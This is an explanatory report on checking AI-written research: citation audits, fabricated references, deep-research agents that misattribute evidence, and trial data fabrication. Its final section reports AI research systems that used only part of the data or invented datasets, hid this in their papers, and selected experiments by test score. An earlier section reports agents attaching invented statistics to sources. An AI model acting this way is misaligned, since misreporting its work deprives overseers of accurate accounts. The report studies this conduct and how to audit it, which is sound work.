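People can also find the right passage and misread it. Among Si and colleagues' participants who had both the paragraphs and a correct explanation but still judged the claim wrongly, the most common reason was misinterpreting the evidence, and the second most common was that the paragraphs didn't contain enough evidence. The software had failed to retrieve everything needed to judge almost a fifth of the claims, and accuracy was lower on those claims.

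Reviewers judge answers much more accurately when they know the relevant material. In the entrance exam study, people who said they knew how to solve a problem correctly judged 80% of the answers they saw without an explanation, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve it. But general expertise in a field doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will recognise an error in a particular sentence. The DeepFact specialists had published in their fields and still missed many altered claims.

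The reviewers seem to have struggled mainly to find the evidence. Once a verifier showed it to them, they usually judged it well and needed much less time. Huang and colleagues saw something similar when AI verifiers audited one another. A weak verifier auditing a strong one did about as well as a strong one auditing a weak one, which suggests that the available evidence limited the audits more than the auditor's skill in weighing it did.

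For a committee with a few hours, this favours having someone else search for the relevant passages so that the committee can spend its time judging them. The committee would then depend on how thorough that search was.

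## Audits of AI-written reports and published papers

Researchers who plant errors in a report know how many there are to find, but auditors of published reports and papers don't, so they have to check citations one by one. Software can look up millions of cited works in an index, but checking whether those works support the claims requires examining the documents, so audits of citation support are much smaller.

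### The Lancet audit

In May 2026, The Lancet published *Fabricated citations*, a research letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They audited 2.47 million biomedical papers, containing 125.6 million references, that had appeared between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a public archive of journal articles.

The audit covered only the 97.1 million references with a standard identifier, such as the number that the PubMed index gives each article. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) describe the procedure, which went roughly like this:

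1. Software looked up each identifier and compared the record it found with the reference in the paper.
2. Filters set aside harmless mismatches, such as abbreviated titles.
3. Software searched for the remaining references in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.
4. If the reference matched a real publication, the audit counted it as a reference error. If none of the four databases had it, the audit counted it as fabricated.

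Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, or about one in 24,000 of the references they checked. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. This is a problem for anyone who relies on syntheses, because clinical guideline writers often start from reviews. Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, but The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated, all 18 closely matching the paper's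 narrow surgical subject. When Topaz and colleagues did the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

Topaz and colleagues estimated their audit's precision, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, but not its recall, the share of fabricated references that get flagged. How far to trust the count depends on both, and without an estimate of recall, readers can't tell how many fabricated references the audit missed. In Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, who led the joint position statement on AI in evidence synthesis, called the findings serious. But she noted that the researchers had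 validated their AI-assisted method on only 500 records and published few details of how it worked.

The audit also left out 28.5 million references because they had no identifier. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the excluded references probably include many of the fakes. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggests that some of the fakes in the audit had identifiers only because publishers' software had matched them to the wrong paper. The same reader claims to have found more than 300 suspicious articles by searching for references that list both "Doe J" and "Smith J".

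### A much larger estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, took a different approach. They searched two large databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. This method doesn't need identifiers and doesn't try to determine which references are fake. The search matched 95.1% of the references. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that weren't academic works, such as news articles. They re-extracted badly parsed titles and searched again, which left 1.54% unmatched, and looked these up in Google Scholar.

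Some real references always fail to match, because of typing errors or because no database covers the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore took the unmatched rate from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to AI. For example, if 0.5% of references had no match in 2021 and 0.8% had none in 2025, they would put hallucinated citations at 0.3%. These are their estimates for August 2025:

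| Archive | Hallucinated share of references | Number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Assuming that these trends continued to the end of the year, they estimate 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025 across the four archives.

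The estimate for PubMed Central in that single month is twice the number that the Lancet audit found there in over three years. Even in late 2025, the Lancet audit found only about one fabricated reference in 7,700, compared with about one in 370 in Zhao and colleagues' estimate. The missing identifiers probably explain much of this twentyfold gap. The Lancet audit also required evidence against each reference it counted, while Zhao and colleagues count everything above the baseline, including any increase that AI didn't cause. For example, their estimate would have risen if databases had become slower to add new papers.

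Two findings support the AI explanation. arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more hallucinated citations (a correlation of 0.44), and so did individual papers with more of these signs. Zhao and colleagues may have missed many fakes. They checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors would pass. They also accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fake could pass once enough papers had copied it. They found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. An overseer who searches for a suspicious title may find it listed even though nobody wrote the paper.

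Fake references are spread thinly across papers, which is the pattern spot checks are worst at catching. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1 points.

Fake references may also indicate problems with the real references in the same paper. Zhao and colleagues took papers with unmatched references and compared their genuine references with those in similar papers that had no unmatched ones. The genuine references in the first group favoured prolific and highly cited authors more, as the fakes did. The researchers suggest that AI models had recommended many of these real works too. If so, some of these papers may overlook relevant work by less famous researchers, and checking that the references exist would not reveal the omission.

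### Fabricated citations at NeurIPS

Software could find these errors, often in papers that several expert reviewers had already read. The best-documented example is NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, whose 2025 meeting accepted 5,290 papers after three to five reviewers had assessed each one. GPTZero, a Canadian company, ran 4,841 of the accepted papers through its citation checker, and its staff reviewed what the software flagged. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, list 100 confirmed cases in 53 papers (51 elsewhere in the article), or about 1% of those scanned.

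GPTZero sells this checker, and the article ends by promoting it. The company says the tool catches 99 of every 100 flawed citations but also flags many that are fine, because it flags any citation it can't find online. GPTZero published every citation on its list, so anyone can look them up.

Readers could recognize some of the hallucinated references without looking them up. One listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others" and promised a web address "to be updated". Another credited "John Doe and Jane Smith", and a few had identifiers ending in "XXXX". The reviewers could see all of this, and the conference had told them to report hallucinations, according to a board statement quoted by the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. Presumably few reviewers read the reference lists closely.

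Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by what was wrong with them:

- 66 were invented from start to finish.
- 27 mixed real and false details, such as real authors with a paper they never wrote.
- 4 had a working identifier that led to a different paper.
- 2 were unfinished templates.
- 1 had a plausible title in the right field, but no such paper exists.

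False links were more common than the third category suggests, because Ansari noted them as a secondary problem in another 29 citations. Seeing that such a link opens a real paper doesn't confirm the citation, so reviewers also need to compare the title.

Ansari also reports that all 100 citations combined several kinds of fault, and suggests that this is why reviewers missed them. But he assigned every citation both a main and a secondary category, so the result follows from his method. His suggestion also doesn't explain why reviewers missed the placeholder name "Firstname Lastname".

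Another of Ansari's conclusions looks wrong when checked against GPTZero's list. He found one of the invented references, to a paper called *Neuralrgb-d*, in the first version of an earlier preprint, *NFL-BA: Improving endoscopic SLAM with near-field light bundle adjustment*, and inferred that an AI model had learned it from contaminated training data. According to the list, the NeurIPS paper with the fake reference is *NFL-BA: Near-Field Light Bundle Adjustment for SLAM in Dynamic Lighting*. These are almost certainly two versions of the same paper, and the authors probably reused their own reference list. Ansari's discussion of the example doesn't name the NeurIPS paper, so a reader couldn't work this out from it.

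The NeurIPS board replied that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper. For example, an author might describe a real work to an AI model and ask it to format the reference. At least one paper on GPTZero's list seems to fit this explanation. Its authors said they had made a mistake when generating the reference, and they supplied the real one, which has the same first author but a different title. A "hallucinated citation" can therefore be a garbled reference to a real source or a reference to a source that doesn't exist. The overseer can't open either one, but in the first case the evidence exists and the overseer can ask the author for it.

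Counts for the same conference also vary widely. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Russinovich and colleagues that found at least two probably fabricated references in about one in twenty 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. That is more than four times the share of papers in which GPTZero confirmed at least one. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of citation checkers, notes that these tools often look for different errors. Some flag only references they can't find, while others also flag a wrong author, venue or year. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) reports about 300 affected papers at the ACL conferences on language processing.

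### Clues in the reference itself

Invented references differ from real ones in ways that software can learn. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations that ten commercial AI models had produced on request in four academic fields, and found that the fakes named fewer authors, 1.81 on average. A classifier that saw only the text of each reference was tested on citations from models it hadn't been trained on. Given one fake and one real reference at random, it would rate the fake as more suspicious 83.4% of the time.

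So text-only review can do better than chance even at judging whether a citation exists. But searching an index is more reliable and barely slower, so a score like this is mainly useful for deciding which citations to look up first.

In the same study, citations that three or more models agreed on were accurate 95.6% of the time, compared with 16.5% without that filter. The earlier point that a second AI system's agreement can add little probably applies less here, because models that invent a title will rarely invent the same one. They could much more easily share a mistaken belief about what a real paper found. Agreement also favours works that many models know, so a recent, little-cited trial like Brandt's might well fail such a test although it exists.

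In 3,030 responses, none of the models gave formal citations unless asked. Citations usually make a text easier to check, but a model that can't look up sources may invent citations when asked for them.

### Deloitte, KPMG and other reports

Journals and conferences have reviewers, but a consultancy's report may go straight to the client, who is then the overseer.

In 2025, Deloitte delivered a 234-page report to the Australian government that contained fabricated references, and the firm refunded A$98,000. GPTZero later ran the report through its checker and says that more than 30 of the 141 citations had some problem and 19 were hallucinations. The company also says its tool would have saved about $5,000 per citation, which is roughly the refund divided by 19.

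That is a sales pitch, but checking whether the titles existed would have been quick. If each search took two minutes, one person could have looked up all 141 in under five hours.

KPMG's case is more extreme. *A major KPMG report on AI* (Hale, June 2026) reported that a publication by the firm about AI was full of AI hallucinations. According to GPTZero, only 5 of the publication's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources. Some of the other 40 may be real sources cited with the wrong author or address, but someone checking the report would still have to track down nearly every source themselves.

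GPTZero did the counting in both cases, so the two counts are less independent than they look. But people without a product to sell have found similar errors. Retraction Watch reports that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery did not exist. It also reported on a World Bank paper about obesity with at least 14 fake references.

### From existence to support

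Press coverage of the Lancet audit contains errors that checking whether the source exists would not catch. Retraction Watch gave the number of fabricated references as 4,406 instead of 4,046. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* said at one point that more than 4,000 papers contained such references, when the figure was 2,810. Both described a real journal article, so a reader would need that article, or another account of it, to notice the errors.

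Several people who study fabricated references think that inaccurate citations of real papers are the bigger problem. Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet audit was "low-hanging fruit", and that inaccurate, biased or incomplete citations matter more and are much harder to detect. Zhao and colleagues also believe that real papers cited for things they don't say are more common than invented ones, though they can't show this with their data. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* says that nobody has checked whether the content of the NeurIPS papers is accurate.

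### How research agents lose track of their evidence

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) is the most detailed recent audit of citation support. It tested three open-source deep research systems, MS-Agent, TrajectoryKit and Nvidia's AI-Q, on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a standard benchmark for such systems. The three had held the top places among open-source systems on a public leaderboard.

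Each system divides the work among several AI agents. Searchers condense the web pages they find, researchers turn that material into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. MS-Agent also has a reporter that writes the chapters. The web material may therefore be rewritten three or four times before it reaches a reader, much like the books that Wu and colleagues' model summarised.

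An AI judge, GPT-5 mini, picked out the sentences that needed a citation and checked whether the cited pages supported them. It used the system's stored copies of the pages, which avoids problems with paywalls and pages that have since changed. Citation recall, the share of those sentences that passed, was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

Hirsch and colleagues then traced the failures to the agents responsible. For example, a final report might say "velotrine prevents migraine attacks in adults" and cite Harker, whose trial enrolled only a narrow group of women. The judge first compares the sentence with what the orchestrator was given. If the researcher's notes also said "adults", the orchestrator only repeated them, so the judge checks the researcher next. If the passage the researcher received described the women, the researcher introduced the error.

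This method sorts errors into four types. A hallucination is a sentence that the agent's input doesn't fully support, which includes over-general claims like the one about Harker as well as pure inventions. The other three concern only the citations. The agent may have used material that had no citation, left the citation out, or kept only some of the citations it needed.

A reader who opens the cited page can't tell these errors apart, because in every case the page doesn't support the sentence. But the consequences are different, because a sentence with a missing citation may still rest on something the system read. The last column below is a rough estimate of the share of sentences that fail because of a hallucination, calculated by multiplying the share of sentences that failed by the share of traced errors that were hallucinations.

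| System | Sentences that their citations support | Hallucinations among the errors | Sentences that fail through hallucination (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 31% | 13% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 11% | 8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% | 88% |

AI-Q's citation recall is twice that of MS-Agent, but MS-Agent may make fewer unfounded claims. Some of its citations point to the system's internal notes instead of the web pages those notes were based on. An overseer with only the cited pages would have to reject most of MS-Agent's report, but could recover the evidence for many of the rejected sentences if they also had the process record.

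TrajectoryKit's main fault, the more dangerous one, is that its orchestrator repeatedly attached precise but invented statistics to sources that don't contain them. Yet its reports scored about as well as MS-Agent's on the benchmark's measure of overall quality. A developer who looked only at that measure would not have known that 93% of the sentences needing a citation lacked proper support.

Most mistakes seem to occur when an agent combines several documents. AI-Q's searcher made mistakes in 62.0% of the sentences it wrote when summarising all the pages from a search, and its researcher in 70.8%. MS-Agent's searcher, which summarised one page at a time with the small model GPT-5 nano, made mistakes in 0.9%. The agents ran on different models, so these rates aren't directly comparable. But TrajectoryKit, which used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, throughout, showed the same pattern, with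 mistakes in 14.9% of the sentences in its one-page summaries and 50.0% of those in its researcher's notes.

Most excerpts copied word for word kept their meaning, but the judge found that 3.8% of AI-Q's and 6.4% of MS-Agent's had lost context they needed. These rates give some idea of how often a verified quote might mislead even when nobody intends it to. They don't account for excerpts that other pages contradict.

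Using excerpts may also improve the reports. In a second test, on 50 questions, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the excerpts in place of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, with no clear change in the quality score. Just telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information had almost the same effect (69.6%). Each of these figures has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvements could be partly or wholly due to chance.

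The judge makes mistakes, so the shares of each error type are approximate. Graduate students classified 50 of AI-Q's sentences by hand, and their final labels matched the judge's for 76% of them. The students took about ten minutes per sentence, even though they only had to compare it with the text that the agent had received.

These results may also understate what the best current systems can do, because the three systems are open-source and the models named here date from 2025. Like any sentence-by-sentence check, the audit does not measure omissions.

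### What reviewers catch before publication

Topaz started his audit after an AI app he was using to polish one of his papers inserted a fake reference. He told CBS News that it got past several rounds of peer review before an editor noticed it. Because the editor caught it, that reference would never appear in an audit of published papers. Such audits count the errors reviewers missed and can't measure how many they stopped.

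Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. But the moderators reject only a minority of manuscripts and don't systematically check references, so an estimated 78.8% of hallucinated references were still posted on arXiv.

They also compared 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references with the versions that journals later published. The published versions still contained 85.3% of the hallucinated references. Journals therefore removed at most about 15%, and the authors may have made some of those corrections themselves. This probably underestimates what reviewers catch overall, because a paper rejected over its references might never be published and would then be missing from the sample.

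Laboratory tests can't show how many hallucinated citations authors catch before publication. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of the citations that AI models produced were hallucinated. In published papers, the rate is mostly below 1%. Careful authors may account for some of the difference, but so may AI tools that search the web and authors who don't get their references from AI.

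### Whether AI wrote the text

A fabricated reference doesn't prove that an AI model wrote the paper, or even the reference. The Lancet audit couldn't establish causes, but it gives AI tools as the likely explanation because the rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT would have started to reach the archive in large numbers. It also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that produce fake papers for sale, as possible causes. It found eleven papers in one surgical journal that shared two authors and contained 15 fabricated references, on subjects as far apart as gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

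Software that detects AI-written text doesn't settle the question either. GPTZero's chief executive told Sharon Goldman that about half of the NeurIPS papers with hallucinated citations were probably AI-generated or written with heavy use of AI. In the other half, researchers may have used AI only for the references.

The organisers of the 2026 conference had a similar difficulty when they tested 969 submissions to its position paper track with a detector called Pangram, which gave 273 of them (28.2%) a score of 100%. This score means that Pangram, which examines a paper in sections, found AI-generated text in every section. In a post on the results, NeurIPS warns that it doesn't mean AI wrote the whole paper. Earlier audits had put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, which would imply at most about one mistaken result among the 969, but the organisers still found the number of papers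 scoring 100% surprisingly high and compared it with results from similar conferences.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would be a poor guide to which references to check. For example, the fake reference in Topaz's paper came from an app he was using only to polish his own work.

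## Comparisons of published accounts with the data behind them

In September 2018 the journal *Anaesthesia* provisionally accepted a clinical trial. One of its editors, John Carlisle, took the paper through five revisions. The journal published it in March 2019 and that month asked the authors for their spreadsheet of individual patients, which had 536 rows and 91 columns. When Carlisle sorted the rows by age, height and weight, he saw that someone had copied whole segments of data from one place to another.

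A literature review that reported this trial exactly as published would have passed every audit described so far, because those audits compare a text with the documents it cites. Finding this kind of error requires comparing the cited documents with the data behind them.

### Trials with and without patient data

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle read each manuscript and compared it with the trial's protocol and with other papers by the same authors. For 153 trials he also had individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each participant and a column for each measurement.

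He counted copied figures, repeated blocks of values, impossible values and wrong calculations as false data, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the problems were bad enough that a journal would have to retract the paper.

| What Carlisle had | Trials | With false data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| Patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
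| All trials | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Carlisle identified three "zombie" trials, which he judged fatally flawed by false data, without individual patient data, from faults visible in the papers themselves. One gave 32 results as numbers of patients, and every number was even. Another had 23 p-values, of which 21 were wrong. The third contained graphs and data copied from a published paper. A spreadsheet of patient data gives an editor far more to check. The typical spreadsheet Carlisle examined had about 4,500 cells, while a paper usually summarises five characteristics of the patients at the start of the trial.

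The gap between 2% and 44% is probably inflated, because the trials with data weren't a random selection. Until early 2019, the journal asked for spreadsheets only if something had raised suspicion, such as incredible results or earlier false data from the same authors. It had data for 16 of the 314 trials from that period, and eight of the 16 contained false data. From March 2019 it asked for data with every trial from the seven countries that submitted the most: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, add that it also asked for data from any trial it had provisionally accepted. Under this policy it had data for 137 of 212 trials.

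The change of policy allows a fairer comparison. Carlisle found false data in 4% of all trials before it and 29% after it. These percentages include the trials that came without data, so picking out suspicious ones can't explain the rise. A change in where the trials came from can't explain it either, because the share for the seven countries alone rose from 12 of 184 trials (7%) to 50 of 126 (40%). (These counts are approximate, because his table of results by country adds up to 75 trials with false data, two more than his text gives.) Unless trials from those countries suddenly became much worse, most of the increase came from seeing the data.

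The same table suggests that much of the false data was not fraud. After the policy change, 28 trials from other countries also came with spreadsheets. Twelve of them had false data, about the same share as for the seven countries. But Carlisle called only one of the 28 a zombie, compared with 34 of 108 for the seven countries. The journal published two trials after working with the authors to correct what it took to be minor, unintentional errors.

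All of this depends on the judgement of one editor, Carlisle, who says the most important problem with his paper is that it "records my opinion". He wonders whether his expectations made him look harder at trials from China and Egypt.

Bramley and colleagues re-examined 209 trials from the later period to see whether anything in the manuscripts could have identified the zombies, which they call problematic trials. All 35 problematic trials had patient data available. They tended to have fewer authors and none had recruited patients at more than one centre, but nothing else reliably distinguished them. One of the researchers also used the Cochrane Risk of Bias tool, a standard checklist for appraising trials, to score the trials that had raised concerns, without knowing how serious those concerns were. This produced a "high risk" rating for 34% of the problematic trials and 44% of those with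 lesser faults. An AI system or a person who scored every trial in a review this way would therefore have had little warning about the worst ones.

This does not independently confirm Carlisle's results, because Bramley and colleagues used the journal's original investigations to decide which trials were problematic. Finding patient data behind all 35 is also less surprising than it sounds, because evidence of fabrication in the data was one of the main reasons for calling a trial problematic.

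### Asking for the data

Editors can usually get data if they ask before publication. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) reports that the same journal requested patient data and statistical code for every trial it sent for peer review over nine months. Of 68 sets of authors, 59 (87%) supplied the data, although most of their manuscripts hadn't mentioned whether data were available. Only 24 (35%) supplied code that Bramley could identify as complete, and several sent files labelled as code that contained none.

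Authors who want a paper accepted have more reason to cooperate with an editor than to answer a stranger who writes two years later. An overseer of AI-written reviews can therefore infer little from the 87% about their own chances of getting data. Bramley notes that earlier studies of data requests found less cooperation.

When asked for their data, six of the 68 sets of authors (9%) reported errors in their own manuscripts that nobody at the journal had pointed out. A request for data can therefore improve a paper even if no one analyses the data. Bramley didn't have the resources to check whether the results could be reproduced.

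### Suspicious statistics are not proof of fraud

An overseer without the data might try to detect bad trials from the published figures, using a method for which Carlisle is known. If researchers assign patients to groups at random, the groups' average ages, weights and so on should differ by about as much as chance would produce. Averages that are too similar or too different suggest that something went wrong. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) reports that Carlisle used this method in 2012 on the trials of a single researcher, and that an investigation then led to 172 retractions.

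The method works much less well on single trials. It combines the comparisons within a trial into one p-value, and a very low value is grounds for suspicion. But a journal that requested spreadsheets only for trials with a value below 0.01, the threshold that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had used to start an investigation, would have missed 84% of the submitted trials in which Carlisle found false data.

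The method can also raise suspicion about sound trials. Klang and Olsson applied it to 568 published trials from all areas of medicine. They found extreme results in 26.2%, when chance should produce 10%, and concluded that this indicated problems with randomisation. Some authors had probably confused two measures of spread, the standard deviation and the standard error. Allowing for that reduced the figure to 20.6%. The method also treats a patient's characteristics as unrelated, but some are related. For example, heavier patients tend to have higher blood pressure. When Klang and Olsson assumed a moderate correlation of 0.4 between all characteristics, the original 26.2% fell to 17.1%, and with a correlation of 0.8 it fell to 9.2%. A correlation of 0.8 between every pair is unrealistic, so some of the excess is probably real. These results can't show how much is due to faulty randomisation.

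Bolland, Avenell and Grey (2025), in *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, reanalysed figures that another team had collected from 167 trials published in spine journals. For one trial, the figures showed nine smokers and 38 non-smokers in a group of 43 participants. The cause of such an anomaly is hard to find. The trial's investigators might have invented or mistyped the numbers, or the other team might have copied them wrongly. Bolland and colleagues also failed to reproduce a third of the p-values they checked.

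They argue that nobody should allege fraud from published figures alone, because only an investigation can establish why the figures are wrong. For the same reason, they reject the other team's conclusion that readers can generally assume these trials are genuine. Someone deciding whether to rely on a single trial may not need to know the cause, because the trial is unreliable either way. But the cause matters for judging the same authors' other trials, since fabrication would cast doubt on all of them and a typing error reveals little about them.

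### Removing doubtful trials from Cochrane reviews

Cochrane's systematic reviews are among the most careful syntheses in medicine, and many clinical guidelines draw on them. Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic (*Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, 2023) tested how far such reviews depend on trials that may not be trustworthy. They applied a screening tool to all 374 trials in 18 published Cochrane reviews about nutrition during and after pregnancy. The tool's questions include whether a trial's researchers registered it in advance, whether they could plausibly have recruited so many patients in the time, and whether they will share their protocol or data when asked.

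At first 128 trials failed. Weeks and colleagues tried to contact each trial's authors, except for three trials that already had a retraction or a published warning. Authors replied about 43 trials, and their answers cleared 35. The researchers removed the remaining 93 trials, a quarter of the total, from the reviews. Fourteen of the 18 reviews lost at least one trial, and at least one review lost 70% of its trials. In six reviews, the results changed enough to matter to doctors or researchers.

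A reader who compared those six reviews with the papers they cited could have found every number correct, but the conclusions would still have depended on trials that failed the screening.

Failing this test is much weaker evidence against a trial than the copied blocks in Carlisle's spreadsheets are. Weeks and colleagues listed 90 of the 93 trials as "awaiting classification" and excluded only the three with a retraction or warning. Common problems were no advance registration and an implausibly short time between a trial's end and its publication. Some trials failed only because they had appeared as conference abstracts and their authors couldn't supply more information. Excluding such trials is cautious but may remove sound evidence.

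Later accounts make this work sound more conclusive. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, report that 95 of the 374 trials "merited exclusion". The extra two may come from an earlier version of the analysis, but the wording also treats unanswered questions as a verdict. Shivantha and colleagues then combine this result with Carlisle's to support an estimate that at least 25% of the trials behind clinical practice are untrustworthy. Both studies contain a figure of about a quarter, but the two figures measure different things, so their agreement adds little support for the estimate. Carlisle's is the share of zombies among trials with spreadsheets, some of which he had requested because the trials looked suspicious. The share among all submissions was 8%. The Cochrane figure is the share of published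 trials that failed a checklist.

Journals retract bad trials too slowly for retraction to be a practical alternative to screening. Shivantha and colleagues wrote to journals about 891 papers they considered potentially untrustworthy. By April 2024 the journals had decided on 263, retracting 152 and publishing expressions of concern about another 75. The estimated median time to a decision was 38 months. During that time an AI system could accurately cite one of these papers, and an overseer who checked for retractions would find nothing.

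Shivantha and colleagues describe a case in which a single trial dominated the combined evidence on the foetal pillow, a device used in caesarean sections. The journal retracted the trial five years after concerns were first raised, and medical guidelines then had to change.

### Journal articles and the reports behind them

An article about a genuine trial can also leave out results that a review would need. Drug companies write a clinical study report on each trial for regulators, and each report can run to a thousand pages. Hodkinson, Gamble and Tudur Smith (2016), in *Reporting of harms outcomes*, compared these reports with journal articles for trials of orlistat, a weight-loss drug. They found 31 published trials, asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the study reports, and received five. Roche had not sponsored 17 of the other trials, and the remaining nine were too old for its disclosure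 policy.

The articles averaged about 7,300 words and the study reports about 163,000, even without the parts Roche withheld. Hodkinson and colleagues listed the adverse events (any medical problems patients had during the trial) in both types of document. For one trial, the article named 17 of 18 types of adverse event. For three others, two articles named one type each and the third named none, at most 5% of the total in each case. None of these articles indicated that the list was incomplete.

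Where an article and a study report both counted the same type of event, the numbers matched in all but one case. A fact-checker comparing the two line by line would therefore have found almost no errors in the articles. But the articles left out information that was in the reports, and a review based on the articles would have had the same omissions, however carefully the reviewer read them.

According to the study reports, most of the adverse events missing from the articles were mild to moderate and unrelated to the drug. When Hodkinson and colleagues pooled the trials, only two of the omitted events, dry skin and discoloured faeces, were significantly more common with orlistat. But the study reports also contained serious adverse events that the articles didn't mention. For six side effects that appeared in both kinds of document, including faecal incontinence, the pooled estimates from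 the articles differed clearly from those from the study reports.

Five trials of one drug can't show how common such gaps are. The manufacturer, Roche, also wrote the study reports, which were themselves summaries. It withheld the listings for individual patients, so Hodkinson and colleagues couldn't check its counts or its judgement that an event was unrelated to the drug.

### AI-run research with and without its logs

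AI systems now also do research of their own and write papers about it, so an AI-written review may cite work that no person carried out. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both can propose a hypothesis, write and run the code to test it, and produce a finished paper on machine learning. The researchers looked for four faults:

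- Inappropriate benchmark selection is testing a method on datasets that make it look good.
- Data leakage is letting a model learn from the data that should be kept for testing it, like a student who sees the exam questions in advance.
- Metric misuse is choosing a measure of success because it flatters the results.
- Post-hoc selection bias is testing many versions of a method and reporting only the one that happened to score best on the test data.

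Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems wouldn't have seen it before. In it, a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes. In some experiments they secretly made 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data wrong, so that a score well above 80% or 70%, respectively, would be a warning sign. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. They found that in its suspiciously good runs it had often used only part of the dataset or made up a new one, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention this.

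Researchers tested two AI research systems, The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory, for selection bias by giving each one five completed experiments to choose from. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%. Each system's paper reports only the experiment it chose, so a reader needs the logs to see the other four.

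Luo and colleagues then tested how well an auditor, the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 research projects, half of which had it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. No human reviewers took part.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper only | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
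| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection bias | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the auditor flagged 47.0% of the faulty projects and 44.3% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so a flag was almost worthless as evidence. With logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the faulty projects and 30.0% of the sound ones, a ratio of 2.6. If one project in five had a particular fault, a flag from the auditor with logs and code would raise the probability of that fault from 20% to about 39%, and no flag would lower it to about 7%. Most flags would still be false, but the results would be useful for deciding which projects to examine more closely.

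The test probably favoured the logs. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them by hand. To create data leakage, for example, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper unchanged, the auditor couldn't have found the fault there. The edited logs may also have shown the fault more clearly than real ones would. The auditor's instructions also described the fault to look for, which a reviewer of a new paper wouldn't know. Because the auditor received the logs and code together, the results don't show how much each contributed.

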